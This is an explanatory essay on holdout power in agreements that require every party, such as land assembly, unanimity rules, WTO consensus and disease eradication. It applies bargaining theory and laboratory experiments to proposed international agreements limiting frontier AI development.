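# Holdout power of the last required party in AI agreements that need everyone

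## What is a holdout, and when does an agreement need everyone?

Some agreements are worth having only if every party that matters joins them. Examples include a campaign to wipe out a disease and the purchase of twenty adjoining plots for a runway. On some accounts, an international treaty limiting the most advanced artificial intelligence would be another. A party that has not yet agreed to such a deal can ask for money, technology or exemptions in return for its signature, or it can block the deal altogether. A party that withholds consent the others need is a *holdout*, and its leverage over them is its holdout power. Economists and lawyers have studied holdout power mostly in land sales, voting rules and treaty-making, and most of the vocabulary comes from those areas.

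Suppose three states are negotiating a treaty. Each gains 10 if all three join, and nobody gains anything otherwise. The *surplus*, meaning the total gain from agreement over no agreement, is 30. Each state's *disagreement payoff*, which is what it expects to get if the talks fail, is 0. (Bargaining theorists often call this the threat point. *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011) uses that term in its model of a buyer assembling plots of land.) Now suppose two of the states have agreed and the third has not. The two will lose a total of 20 if the third refuses, so it can ask them for any payment up to 20. If they pay 20, the third state gets the entire surplus of 30, and the other two are as well off as they would be with no treaty. Paying more would leave them worse off than having no treaty.

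The third state can get at most 20, and it may get less. It also loses 10 if the talks collapse, so it would sign without payment and would even pay up to 10 to save the treaty. Any payment between those limits leaves all three states at least as well off as they would be if the talks failed. The third state is in this position only because the other two agreed first.

The ceiling depends on what the other two could do alone. If a treaty between just the two of them would still bring each of them 6, they lose 4 each when the third state stays out, so they would pay at most 8 in total for its signature. Suppose instead that a treaty between the two would leave each of them 2 worse off than no treaty, because they would bear the burden of restraint while the third carried on as before. They would then rather scrap the treaty than keep it, and the ceiling goes back to 20, provided they can still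 undo what they have signed. A party is a *required party* if the others would rather have no agreement than one without it, or if the rules forbid an agreement without it.

### Law, fact and conditional promises

The law can make a party's consent necessary even when the deal would work without that party. Under a *unanimity rule*, a proposal passes only if every member agrees. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, had such a rule for amendments. In February 1781 Congress proposed an amendment that would let it levy a five percent duty on imports to pay the war debt. Rhode Island's legislature refused in November 1782, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Introduction to Ratification in Rhode Island* (2023). It was the only state to refuse, and its refusal killed the measure.

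Diplomats use a softer version, the *consensus rule*, under which a body adopts a text only if no state formally objects. The World Trade Organization (WTO) works this way, counting only objections from members present at the meeting. At a 2024 conference, 126 of its 166 members asked it to add to its rulebook an agreement on making foreign investment easier, which would have bound only the members that joined it. India objected, which blocked the agreement at that conference. Van den Bossche argues in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (2025) that the agreement would have imposed no obligation on India and harmed none of its interests. India rejects negotiations that the whole membership has not approved, and it wants older issues of concern to developing countries dealt with first. In March 2026 India blocked the agreement again, this time alone. By then the agreement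 had 131 backers, according to Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal in SMN News' *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation* (2026). India is a required party only because of the consensus rule. It isn't one by the preference test, since the backers would willingly go ahead without it.

People can change such rules because people wrote them. In 1787, the framers of the US Constitution dropped unanimity and required only nine of the thirteen states to ratify. The National Constitution Center says this was meant to secure broad agreement without letting a few states, "Rhode Island in particular", block the Constitution. Article VII, in the Illinois Legislative Reference Bureau's text, establishes the Constitution only "between the States so ratifying the Same". Rhode Island could therefore stay out, and did until May 1790, but it could no longer stop the others from going ahead.

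A rule that requires everyone's consent may also require everyone's consent to repeal it. The WTO's members could adopt new procedures for notice periods or deadlocked issues, but South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) points out that such procedures cannot alter the consensus standard, which is set in the founding treaty. Under Article X of that treaty, an amendment to the decision-making article takes effect only once all members have accepted it. Trade β Blog's *WTO Reform* (October 2026) judged that the reform talks had produced many ideas but, so far, little prospect of agreement. The American framers avoided the need for unanimous consent by founding a new union among the states willing to join instead of amending the Articles of Confederation.

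Redrafting an agreement can't remove the need for everyone when that need is a technical fact. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* describes one such case. Let R₀ be the number of people whom one infected person would infect in a population with no immunity. A country eliminates the disease once it has immunized at least a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of its people. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the threshold is five sixths, or 83 percent. The world eradicates the disease only when every country where it circulates has reached the threshold, so the lowest national vaccination rate decides the outcome. A vote to declare polio eradicated with one country missing would not stop the virus from crossing the border, as smallpox did when it returned to Botswana from South Africa after Botswana had eliminated it. In contrast, a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* notes that the world can limit warming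 without Monaco or Montenegro, whose emissions are too small to matter.

An agreement can also need everyone because each party will join only if its rivals do. An AI developer that offers to pause if the others pause, as Anthropic has done, is making this kind of promise. No voting rule or law of nature requires unanimity here, and any party could soften its condition at any time. Whether it would depends on why it set the condition, which outsiders can't tell from the condition itself. If pausing alone would only give a competitor the lead, the party would suffer a real loss, and it won't drop the condition just because somebody asks. If it would actually pause with most of its rivals on board, the condition is a bargaining position.

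Such conditions can persist after an agreement is signed. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers when a state might withdraw from a treaty that caps the computing power used to train an AI system. In Finke's representative case, a state outside the treaty that was far behind acquires enough chips to roughly match the leading members. The members' consent then still depends on the actions of a state that never signed.

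### One developer or all of them

Many arguments for AI agreements start from the premise that one developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe, while a verified limit that prevents it may need every developer capable of causing it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence, holds that one incautious project outside the agreement could undo the restraint of every state inside it. The same problem arises at lower stakes. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the concern is misuse, because one company's safeguards protect little if a competitor deploys a vulnerable system that criminals can exploit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the point to the firms themselves, since a disaster at one careless developer could make the public lose trust in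 all of them.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave this structure its name. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good, a good from which nobody can be excluded, is the sum of what individuals contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described goods for which the amount is instead the smallest single contribution:

X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

He called these *weakest-link* goods. His example was a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so that dyke determines how well everyone is protected, and each inhabitant in effect has a veto over the safety of all. *Best-shot* goods are the opposite extreme, where only the largest contribution counts, as when several teams look for a cure and one success is enough. Restraint in AI resembles the dykes, at least if a single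 unrestrained project can cause the harm that restraint is meant to prevent.

Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that an owner on the island may be able to protect his land without his neighbor. Suppose two people each own half of a square island, so that each has a shoreline equal to two sides of the square. If the eastern owner builds nothing, the western owner can build a third length of dyke down the middle and let the east flood. His wall costs half as much again, but he no longer needs his neighbor. Water still comes in over the lowest point, but only the wall around his own half now matters to him. The cost of the extra length also limits what the neighbor can charge for cooperating, since the western owner won't pay more than it would cost him to build the middle wall.

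The MIRI team argues that a halt does not need complete worldwide adoption so long as the coalition controls the supply of advanced chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, fabricates almost all the processors. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could deny outsiders this hardware. The agreement would then need only the states that can build frontier AI or supply the means of building it. The team concedes that better algorithms developed outside the coalition could erode this advantage, though it expects that to take many years. Finke expects members to press every state capable of hosting frontier AI to sign, but he designs his agreement to survive if some with smaller capabilities do not.

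So a limit on AI is probably not a weakest-link good in the strict sense. Hirshleifer (1985), a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, allowed for intermediate cases in which every contribution counts but the smallest count most. These cases seem to fit a limit on AI better. How well they fit, and whether an agreement needs everyone, depends on what an outsider could do with the chips it already has, which is an empirical question.

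### Holdouts, free riders and honest refusals

A state that stays out of an agreement may be a *free rider* rather than a strategic holdout. A free rider wants the benefit of the agreement without the burden of joining, so it is happy for the others to go ahead without it. A strategic holdout wants to join on better terms, and it loses its leverage once the others find that they can go ahead without it. A government that quietly keeps building AI while its rivals pause, and enjoys the lower risk, is free riding, while one that will sign as soon as it gets a guaranteed supply of chips is holding out.

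*Free Riders, Holdouts, and Public Use* (Miceli 2009) sets out a small game for each problem. In the free-rider game, two people can each buy a unit of a public good. Suppose, for illustration, that a unit costs 10 and brings 6 to each person, whoever buys it. If both buy, each gains 2. But if one buys, the other does better by not buying (a gain of 6 instead of 2), and a lone buyer loses 4, so neither buys. In the holdout game, two neighbors each own a plot worth 10, and a buyer can use both plots together for a project worth 26. If both sell now, they get 13 each. If one sells now for 10, the other can wait and collect 16. Each does better by waiting whatever the other does, so both wait, and the delay destroys part of the gain.

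Both games have bad outcomes, but they need different remedies. In the first, people buy too little of the good, so governments tax them to pay for it. In the second, people sell too little, and the standard remedy is *eminent domain*, the power to take land in return for compensation. Requiring every state to help pay for a treaty would not obtain a signature the treaty still lacks.

Free riding is pointless in a pure weakest-link case. If your neighbor builds a dyke and you do not, you get no protection. Theory therefore predicts less free riding with weakest-link goods than with ordinary ones, and the experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this. But the result concerns people deciding how much to contribute, and does not show what they would do if they could first demand payment for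 contributing. Real cases are also less pure than the model. Barrett shows that as other countries eliminate a disease, the last one imports fewer infections and so has less reason to eliminate the disease itself. It can free ride on this part of the benefit while the world waits for the rest.

Parties whose consent is needed can also have different motives for holding out. Shavell (2007), in *Eminent Domain Versus Government Purchase of Land*, distinguishes the *strategic holdout*, who delays or bargains hard to capture some of the surplus, from the *honest holdout*, who refuses because the offer is worth less to him than what he would give up. In his model, a government needs every plot on a site and makes all the owners one take-it-or-leave-it offer per acre, so no owner can gain by holding out strategically. The purchase still becomes more likely to fail as the number of owners grows,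 because the government doesn't know how much each owner values his land, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who values it above the offer. If each owner independently had a 95 percent chance of accepting, twenty owners would all accept only about 36 percent of the time. Raising the price helps, but Shavell proves that when public money is costly to raise, the chance of success still falls toward zero as the number of owners grows, even at the best price the government could choose.

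The difference matters in the three-state example. Suppose the first two states again gain 10 each from the treaty, but the third loses 5 by joining. The third is now an honest holdout, and the other two can pay it between 5 and 20 in total and leave everyone at least as well off. If it would lose 25 by joining, the others would pay at most 20, which can't cover the loss. The treaty's total losses then exceed its gains, and the third state is right to refuse. Rhode Island in 1782 looks like a mostly honest holdout. Some of its citizens feared that the duty would make Congress independent of the states, and others objected to paying speculators the full face value of debt they had bought cheaply. India's position at the WTO is harder to classify, because its refusal combined an objection of principle with a demand for movement on other issues.

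Some parties are willing to join but unable to. Barrett (2007) notes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate smallpox, so success depended on help from the rest. Their need for money was real, and meeting it was part of the cost of eradication. But a strategic holdout also has an incentive to say it would join if it could afford to, and usually only the state itself knows what joining would cost it.

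## Why did public choice theorists accept less than unanimity?

When a group can act only with everyone's consent, no member has to fear a decision that harms it, but every member can hold out. Public choice is the branch of economics that studies politics on the assumption that voters and officials pursue their own interests. Its founders valued unanimity for this protection but thought most groups should accept less, because getting everyone to agree would take too much bargaining.

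The case for unanimity goes back to an 1896 essay on just taxation by the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. He wanted parliament to vote on each item of spending together with the taxes that would pay for it, and to pass the package only if everyone, or nearly everyone, agreed. If a project is worth more than it costs, some division of the cost must leave every taxpayer better off. Wicksell regarded a failure to find such a division as the only possible proof that the project was not worth having, as Thomas (2023) explains in *Knut Wicksell*.

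Suppose a bridge costs 90 and three taxpayers value it at 60, 35 and 15. If each pays 30, the third loses 15 and votes no. If they pay 50, 28 and 12, all three gain, and the bridge passes. But the third taxpayer might claim that the bridge is worth nothing to him and refuse to pay. The other two value it at 95 between them, so they would rather pay the full 90 than go without. They would even pay him 5 for his vote, which would give him the whole surplus of 20.

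Wicksell knew that a minority with a veto might obstruct, so he accepted approximate unanimity as a reasonable alternative. The reference entry *Wicksell, Knut (1851-1926)* puts his threshold at three quarters or seven eighths of the votes. Filoso (2026), in *The Impossible Unanimity*, attributes the retreat from full unanimity to the fact that one refusal can block what nearly everyone wants, so a veto "invites blackmail". In a parliament of 400 with a seven-eighths rule, fifty members can refuse without blocking a proposal, so no single member's vote is worth much.

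### Two kinds of cost

The American economist James Buchanan translated part of Wicksell's essay. According to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*, he began working out in 1949 how a state could base its taxing and spending on unanimous agreement. In 1962 he and Gordon Tullock published *The Calculus of Consent*, which gave economists their standard account of why a group might choose a rule weaker than unanimity.

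Chapter 6, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* in Econlib's online edition, is about a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which issues will come up or which side he will be on. He expects two kinds of cost. *External costs* are the harm he expects from decisions the group makes against his will. *Decision costs* are the time and effort members spend reaching agreement, including bargaining over shares. Both depend on Nₐ, the number of members out of N who must agree before the group can act.

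External costs are highest when any one member can act for the whole group. If each resident could order repairs to his own street at the town's expense, the town would spend far too much on streets. External costs fall as the rule requires more people to consent, because fewer decisions go against any given person. They reach zero at unanimity, since nobody willingly consents to being harmed, and this is why weaker states value a veto. Decision costs rise as more consents are required, slowly at first, while a member who asks for too much can still be replaced, and then steeply as the rule approaches unanimity.

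The best rule minimizes the sum of external costs and decision costs. For illustration, let p be the share of the group that must agree, and suppose that external costs are 100 × (1 − p)² and decision costs are 50 × p². The total is 37.5 under simple majority and 50 under unanimity. It is lowest, at about 33, when two thirds must agree. Simple majority has no special standing in this theory, and Buchanan and Tullock thought it unlikely to be the best rule for more than a few kinds of decision. If decision costs were zero, unanimity would always be best. In chapter 7, *The Rule of Unanimity*, they conclude that decision costs are the only rational ground for departing from it.

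The answer also depends on the subject of the vote. Where a decision could strip people of property or basic rights, external costs stay high until almost everyone must agree, and a rational person may put up with a great deal of bargaining to keep his veto. States negotiating over their own armed forces or leading industries are probably in this position. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (Nguyen, 2024) shows that if external costs stay high and each new member is easier to persuade because others have already agreed, the total of external and bargaining costs is lowest at one of the two extremes. The group should then either require unanimity or let each member decide individually. With other cost curves, several rules tie for the lowest total, and the theory does not identify a single best one.

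### Why a veto makes members stubborn

Chapter 8, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, explains why the second curve rises so steeply. An agreement that benefits everyone can still be hard to reach, because many different divisions of the gain would leave everyone better off. Buchanan and Tullock call this set of divisions the bargaining range. Within it, whatever one party wins another loses, so each tries to leave the others with as little as they will accept. This haggling adds nothing to the total gain, and in hindsight all of them could see that they would have done better to agree without it.

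The range also gives each party a reason to hide what the deal is worth to it. In the book's example, two people each own some coconuts and some apples, and both would gain by trading one fruit for the other. Each pretends to care less about trading than he does, because the more eager party can be pushed into worse terms. If they trade in small steps, each exchange leaves less gain to bargain over, until neither gets much by bluffing. An ordinary market removes the range almost entirely, because a buyer who finds one seller too greedy can go to another, but members of a group that must decide together can't switch to other partners.

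A third party makes the problem worse. With two people, either can block the whole gain, but the one who refuses also loses his own share and is plainly half responsible for the failure. With three, each consent is still worth the whole gain to the group. In the three-state treaty with a surplus of 30, each state could reason that nobody gets anything without its signature and value that signature at 30, so their claims would add up to 90. Each state also knows that its concession may be wasted if another state refuses, so it feels less responsible for the outcome and is slower to concede. Buchanan and Tullock expected the burden on each member to grow, probably at an increasing rate, as the group got larger.

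Whether the people who must agree can be replaced matters more than how many of them there are. A committee of 51 that needs every vote and an assembly of 100 that needs any 51 must both collect 51 consents, but the assembly has 49 other members to turn to. An assembly member who demands too much is likely to be left out of the majority and get nothing, and so has reason to moderate their demands.

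Their practical example is a zoning variance, which is permission to use land in a way that local rules forbid. Some American towns let 20 percent of the nearby owners block one, so the applicant needs the consent of about 80 percent. If all the owners had to consent, the most stubborn could hold out for the entire gain. Under the 20 percent rule, an owner who turns down a fair offer has to find enough neighbors to join the protest. If he can't, he fails to block the variance and loses the compensation too. The owners keep most of their protection against a harmful development, but no single owner can set the price. A weaker voting rule doesn't help where success technically requires everyone, as with eradicating polio.

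The book is less clear about how much damage the haggling does. In chapter 6, Buchanan and Tullock say that under unanimity agreement "would normally be almost impossible", and that in large groups the cost of bargaining, including the deals that never happen, might approach infinity. In chapter 8, they think it reasonably certain that rational parties will eventually reach an efficient agreement, because they have a reason to keep talking as long as there is something left to gain. On the second view, the holdout wastes time and money but does not prevent the deal, though the delay can still do serious harm if the gain shrinks while the parties talk.

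### Compensation and the status quo

The political theorist Brian Barry objected that unanimity favors the status quo, and so did Douglas Rae, to whom Tullock replied in *Comment on Rae's "The Limits of Consensual Decision"* (1975). An example in Chapter 7 of the *Calculus* illustrates the problem. Buchanan and Tullock say that if a factory's smoke does more harm to the neighborhood than it would cost to remove, everyone can agree to tax the neighbors and pay the factory's owners to install a filter. This works, but the victims pay the polluter. If the neighbors had started with a right to clean air, the factory would have had to buy their consent instead. The starting point matters because unanimity requires everyone's consent only for changes to it. In talks on limiting a dangerous technology, the starting point is usually that anyone may build it, so those who fear the danger have to pay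 those who create it.

Robert Tollison's foreword to Econlib's edition of *The Calculus of Consent* calls the complaint shortsighted because the book inspired many studies of alternatives to ordinary majority rule. That defends the book's influence but doesn't answer the objection to the rule. Wicksell saw the difficulty himself. He held that taxation by consent is fair only if people start from a fair distribution of wealth, but as Filoso points out, reaching that distribution would impose losses on the rich, who could veto it under Wicksell's own rule.

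Another worry is that unanimity stops projects that would do more good than harm. Guttman (1998), in *Unanimity and majority rule*, describes a project with large benefits for a majority and a small loss for a minority. Suppose nine people gain 10 each and one loses 5. The net gain is 85, and anyone who didn't know which of the ten they would be would want the project to go ahead, but the tenth person votes no. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, reply that the nine can compensate the tenth. Because the gains exceed the loss, some payment would leave all ten better off.

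Compensation answers Guttman only if the parties can settle on the amount at a reasonable cost. The nine would pay up to 90 for a vote that costs the tenth person 5 to give, and he alone may know that the figure is 5. Even an honest holdout therefore has a strong reason to act strategically and ask for more. *The Disunity of Unanimity* (2003) argues more generally that the voting rule would not affect the outcome if bargaining were free and members could pay one another, but that when bargaining is costly, unanimity can defeat a measure that every member favors in principle.

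In *The Differential Calculus of Consent*, Parisi and Klick (2002) argue that members of a coalition tend to leave the work of finding a compromise to one another, but do so less when the rule requires more votes. They conclude that the best rule is closer to unanimity than Buchanan and Tullock thought.

Buchanan and Tullock kept unanimity for one decision, the choice of the voting rule itself. They expected people to agree on rules more easily than on particular measures, because nobody can tell in advance whose side a rule will favor. The WTO's members, by contrast, have used their consensus rule for decades and know roughly which votes they would lose without it. Buchanan and Tullock admitted that their account has little relevance where people can foresee lasting coalitions and one of them is already dominant.

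### What happened in the laboratory

A veto might make people vote more stubbornly, but it might also make them more willing to say yes, because they know their vote alone could sink a proposal. Miller and Vanberg tested this with 48 students at Oxford in groups of three. Each group had £20 to divide. Every member proposed a division, all three voted on each proposal, and a computer picked one proposal at random to count. If it failed, the money shrank by 10 percent and the group tried again. Half the students needed two votes out of three to pass a proposal, and the other half needed all three. Each student played fifteen times for money, with new partners each time.

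Standard game theory predicts no delay under either rule. If a proposal fails, 90 percent of the money remains, and a member with the same chances as the other two can expect a third of that, or 30 percent of the original sum. An offer of 30 percent, or slightly more, should therefore be enough to buy a vote. The proposer should buy one vote under majority rule and keep about 70 percent, or buy two under unanimity and keep about 40 percent.

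First-round proposals passed 87 percent of the time under majority rule and 70 percent under unanimity. Part of this gap exists because three yes votes are harder to get than two. The students also rejected poor offers more often under unanimity. They rejected offers at the predicted level 64 percent of the time under unanimity and 48 percent under majority rule. Below that level, they rejected every offer under unanimity and 92 percent under majority rule. Under both rules, they accepted about 90 percent of offers above 31 percent of the money.

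Miller and Vanberg think the students were reacting to the risk of exclusion. Under majority rule, someone who turns down a poor offer may get nothing in the next round, whereas under unanimity nobody can be left out. In 22 cases under unanimity, a student voted against the proposal that the computer then picked to count. These students had turned down 28 percent on average and were offered 32 percent in the next round. But the total had shrunk from £20 to £18, so holding out raised their average share by only 16 pence, from £5.60 to £5.76, and cost the group £2.

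Majority rule was faster for the students but imposed external costs on the members left out, as the theory predicts. Under unanimity, nearly every proposal gave all three members at least 30 percent. Under majority rule, about half the proposals in the first game were equal three-way splits, but proposers soon learned that they needed only one partner. In the last ten games, 78 percent of proposals gave the third member nothing. The extra delay under unanimity cost little by comparison. A failed proposal cost the group £2, so the expected loss in the first round was about 60 pence under unanimity and 26 pence under majority rule. A cautious person might well pay the difference to avoid a large chance of getting nothing.

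*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) reports a second experiment, which compared groups of three with groups of seven. This time, each failed proposal halved the money available. The table gives the share of first-round proposals that passed in each experiment.

| Group size | Money lost after a failure | Passed under majority rule | Passed under unanimity |
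|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 87% | 70% |
| 3 | 50% | 88% | 74% |
| 7 | 50% | 75% | 67% |

Miller and Vanberg found that proposals failed more often in larger groups and under unanimity, as Buchanan and Tullock expected. Buchanan and Tullock also expected unanimity to do more harm as groups grow, but the gap in failure rates between unanimity and majority rule was no wider in groups of seven than in groups of three. Having a veto did not make people tougher in general. In groups of seven, members offered something, but less than an equal share, accepted it 75 percent of the time under unanimity and 51 percent under majority rule. Members were tougher under unanimity only in groups of three, and only when the offer was low.

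Much of the failure in large groups therefore comes from how many people must consent, as it does with Shavell's landowners. In the groups of seven under unanimity, members voted for other people's proposals 91 percent of the time. If the six votes on each proposal were independent, all six would be yes 57 percent of the time. All six were actually yes 67 percent of the time, presumably because a greedy proposal tends to draw several refusals at once.

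Other experiments give conflicting results on whether unanimity is inefficient. Dougherty, Pitts and colleagues (2014), in *An experimental study of the efficiency of unanimity rule and majority rule*, found that majority rule was quicker to reach outcomes that nobody could improve on without hurting somebody else. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2020), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, let the sum at stake vary at random over time, so waiting was sometimes worthwhile. Committees that needed unanimity did at least as well as those that needed a majority, and much better when waiting was likely to bring a larger sum. They rarely delayed without good reason. Whether a veto wastes value seems to depend on how the deal's value changes while the parties negotiate.

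Miller and Vanberg's experiments also leave out several things that give a real holdout its power. Everybody knew how much money was being divided and what each share was worth, so nobody could pretend to value the deal less than they did. The students couldn't talk, and none of them could make a *precommitment*, which means making oneself unable, in advance, to accept less than a stated share. They also voted without seeing the others' votes, so nobody could wait until everyone else had consented and then name a price.

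## Does the last party to agree get the best terms?

When a developer buys up a city block one owner at a time, lawyers and economists usually expect the last owner to get the best price. Theory supports this mainly when the buyer can't undo the earlier purchases. In one experiment the first seller had the advantage instead, and property records only modestly support the view that the last owner does best.

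### One buyer and two owners

Miceli and Segerson look for the simplest conditions under which the last owner does better. A buyer needs n plots for a project. The whole site is worth V to him. A single plot is worth v to him and R to its owner. The project is efficient if V is greater than nR, because the site is then worth more to the buyer than the separate plots are to their owners. Everyone knows all these numbers. The buyer deals with the owners in a fixed order, and every sale is final. Each price follows the *Nash bargaining solution*, which gives two equally strong parties equal shares of what they gain by agreeing instead of walking away.

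With two owners, the place to start is the second sale. The buyer already owns the first plot, and the money he paid for it has gone whatever happens next. If he fails to buy the second plot, he has a lone plot worth v. If he succeeds, he has a site worth V, less the price P₂. The owner receives P₂ and gives up a plot worth R to her. Equal gains mean that

V − v − P₂ = P₂ − R, so P₂ = (V − v + R)/2

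At the first sale the buyer owns nothing yet, so he can walk away at no cost. He can also work out what the second plot will cost him. His gain from going ahead is therefore V − P₁ − P₂, and the first owner's is P₁ − R. Setting these equal gives

P₁ = (V − P₂ + R)/2 = (V + v + R)/4

Suppose the site is worth 100, a lone plot is worth nothing to the buyer, and each owner values her plot at 20. The first owner sells for 30 and the second for 60. The project creates a surplus of 60. The second owner gets 40 of it, and the first owner and the buyer get 10 each. The plots are identical, so the second owner gains four times as much as the first only because the buyer came to her last.

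If each owner values her plot at 40 instead, the project would still produce a surplus of 20. But the buyer can foresee that the second plot will cost him 70. That leaves him at most 30 for the first plot, which its owner won't sell for less than 40. (The formula gives a first price of 35, at which the buyer and the first owner would each lose 5.) So he never starts, and the second owner earns nothing from the very strong position she would have had.

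The buyer goes ahead only if

V ≥ 2R + (R − v)

The extra term, R − v, is the value a lone plot loses when it passes from its owner to the buyer. If the buyer could use or resell a lone plot for what it was worth to its owner, the term would be zero and every efficient project would go ahead. With R and v both at 40, the first owner gets 45, the second gets 50, and the buyer keeps 5. The second owner still gets more, but this no longer stops the project.

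### Longer queues

When v equals R, Miceli and Segerson's formula for the price paid to owner number s out of n is

Pₛ = R + (V − nR)/2ⁿ⁻ˢ⁺¹

The last owner to sell gets half of the surplus, the one before her a quarter, the one before that an eighth, and so on. The buyer keeps as much as the first owner gets. With three owners, the shares in order of sale are an eighth, a quarter and a half, and the buyer keeps the remaining eighth. Each owner's share is half the next owner's because each owner splits equally with the buyer what the buyer expects to have left after paying the later owners.

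Long queues of owners are a much bigger obstacle to a purchase when an incomplete site is worthless, because the buyer then goes ahead only if V is at least (2ⁿ − 1) × R. With three owners, the site must be worth seven times as much as one plot. With five owners it must be worth 31 times as much, and with ten owners 1,023 times, although the ten plots together are worth only ten times as much as one.

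Developers do build on sites with ten owners, though the model implies that hardly anyone would. They manage it partly by avoiding the conditions the model assumes. In 1964 the Walt Disney Company wanted a large tract of Florida swampland that belonged to hundreds of people. The American Economic Association's *Is it too hard for cities to get denser?* (2016) recounts how the company bought thousands of acres cheaply through seemingly unrelated shell companies. Nearby prices rose sharply after the *Orlando Sentinel* broke the story in October 1965. Until then the owners hadn't known there was a surplus to claim, whereas the owners in the model know exactly what the site is worth. States negotiating a treaty in the open can't use Disney's method.

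### Why the last owner does so well

A party's *exposure* is the loss it risks when it makes concessions it can't take back before the others have agreed. In the example with prices of 30 and 60, the buyer has spent 30 on a plot that is useless to him without the second one. Because he can't recover that money whether or not he buys the second plot, he and its owner bargain as if the first had been free. They have 80 to split, which is the value of the site less the 20 that the second plot is worth to its owner.

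Miceli and Segerson test this explanation by letting the buyer cancel earlier purchases without penalty. If the talks with the second owner fail, he now hands back the first plot and recovers his money, so the first price becomes a cost of going ahead. The condition for the second sale is now V − P₁ − P₂ = P₂ − R. The first sale has the matching condition, V − P₁ − P₂ = P₁ − R, and the two together give

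P₁ = P₂ = (V + R)/3

If V is 100 and R is 20, each owner gets 40, and each of the three parties gains 20. The table compares this with final sales for a site worth 100.

| Value of a plot to its owner (R) | Value of a lone plot to the buyer (v) | Sales | First price | Second price | Buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | Final | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | Cancelable | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 40 | 0 | Final | No sale | No sale | 0 |
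| 40 | 0 | Cancelable | 46.7 | 46.7 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 40 | Final | 45 | 50 | 5 |

Option contracts have the same effect in the model. The buyer acquires from each owner the right, but not the duty, to buy her plot at a set price, and uses these rights only once he has all of them. With n owners, every price is (V + R)/(n + 1), and all n + 1 parties gain equally. The buyer then goes ahead with every efficient project. Cancellation removes the advantage of being last, but each owner still has leverage because she can veto the project. The owners' joint share grows with their number, so nine owners would together take nine tenths of the surplus.

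A contract of this kind is a *contingent agreement*, which binds nobody until a stated set or number of parties has joined. It protects the buyer only if he would call the deal off. *A General Theory of Holdouts* (Yu, 2025) makes this point about company takeovers, debt restructuring and other cases. An offer that lapses if anyone refuses solves the problem when the person making it can commit to letting it lapse, but it has little force if everyone expects him to make a new offer the next day.

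Final sales also help people plan, because the other side can't withdraw. Miceli and Segerson warn that owners without that assurance may invest too little. The buyer has a similar problem if he spends money on plans or roads before he buys any land. With two owners and final sales, he keeps only a quarter of the value this spending adds, because the owners take the rest through higher prices. Economists call this *hold-up*. It's a separate problem from the queue, since even a single owner would take half the added value. Allowing cancellation reduces hold-up but doesn't eliminate it, since with two owners the buyer would keep a third.

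### When the owners can see each other's offers

Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta (2009), in *Transparency, Complementarity and Holdout*, drop the fixed queue and let the buyer approach all the owners at once. In their main case, the complete site is worth 1, an incomplete one is worth nothing, and the owners have no other use for their plots. The buyer and the owners take turns naming prices, one side per round, starting with the buyer. An owner who agrees takes her money immediately and leaves. At the end of any round, the buyer can give up and collect a small payoff elsewhere. Each round of delay leaves everyone slightly worse off.

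If the owners can see all of the buyer's offers, the deal can go through almost without delay, and the buyer can keep nearly half of the value. He does this by offering every owner nothing in the first round. All but one accept, and the one who refuses gets about half of the value in the next round. The others accept because everyone expects the buyer to continue if he lacks one plot but quit if he lacks two, so a second owner who refused would end the project and gain nothing.

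This result is even more lopsided than Miceli and Segerson's, but it is only one of many the model allows. In others, the owners all ask for the same price in the second round and sell together, and the buyer's share can be anything between his small outside payoff and one half. With two owners, there is also an outcome in which the buyer quits at the start. Rational bargaining alone doesn't determine whether the last owner gets half of the surplus or no more than her neighbors, because that depends on what each owner expects the others and the buyer to do.

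If the buyer's offers are secret, the deal fails. Suppose there are two owners, and the buyer plans to buy cheaply from the first now and pay the second about half of the site's value in the next round. With secret offers, he would do better to offer the second owner her half now and avoid the delay. The first owner can work this out, so she expects the second to sell in this round, which would leave her as the last owner with a claim to half of the value. Both owners therefore insist on about half, which would leave the buyer with almost nothing, and he takes his small payoff elsewhere. With three owners, the demands would add up to more than the site is worth.

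Disney kept the project itself secret, whereas the owners in this model know everything about the project except each other's prices. A buyer who can't hide what he is building may do better to show everyone his offers, because owners who can see that he has little to lose by quitting will believe that he might quit.

In the model, the buyer's share depends heavily on what he could get if he quit. If he would get nothing, his share falls to almost nothing even when his offers are public. But if he can build something worth more than half of the full project without the last plot, he may keep the entire value, whether or not his offers are public. He may then build without an owner who refuses. This happened to Edith Macefield of Seattle, who turned down $750,000 for her house. The developers redrew their plans, and a shopping mall now surrounds the house on three sides.

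Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta also consider offers that take effect only if every owner accepts. These make an immediate deal possible even under perfect complementarity, where every plot is essential, but the buyer could end up with any share of the surplus, from none to all of it.

### What sellers do in the laboratory

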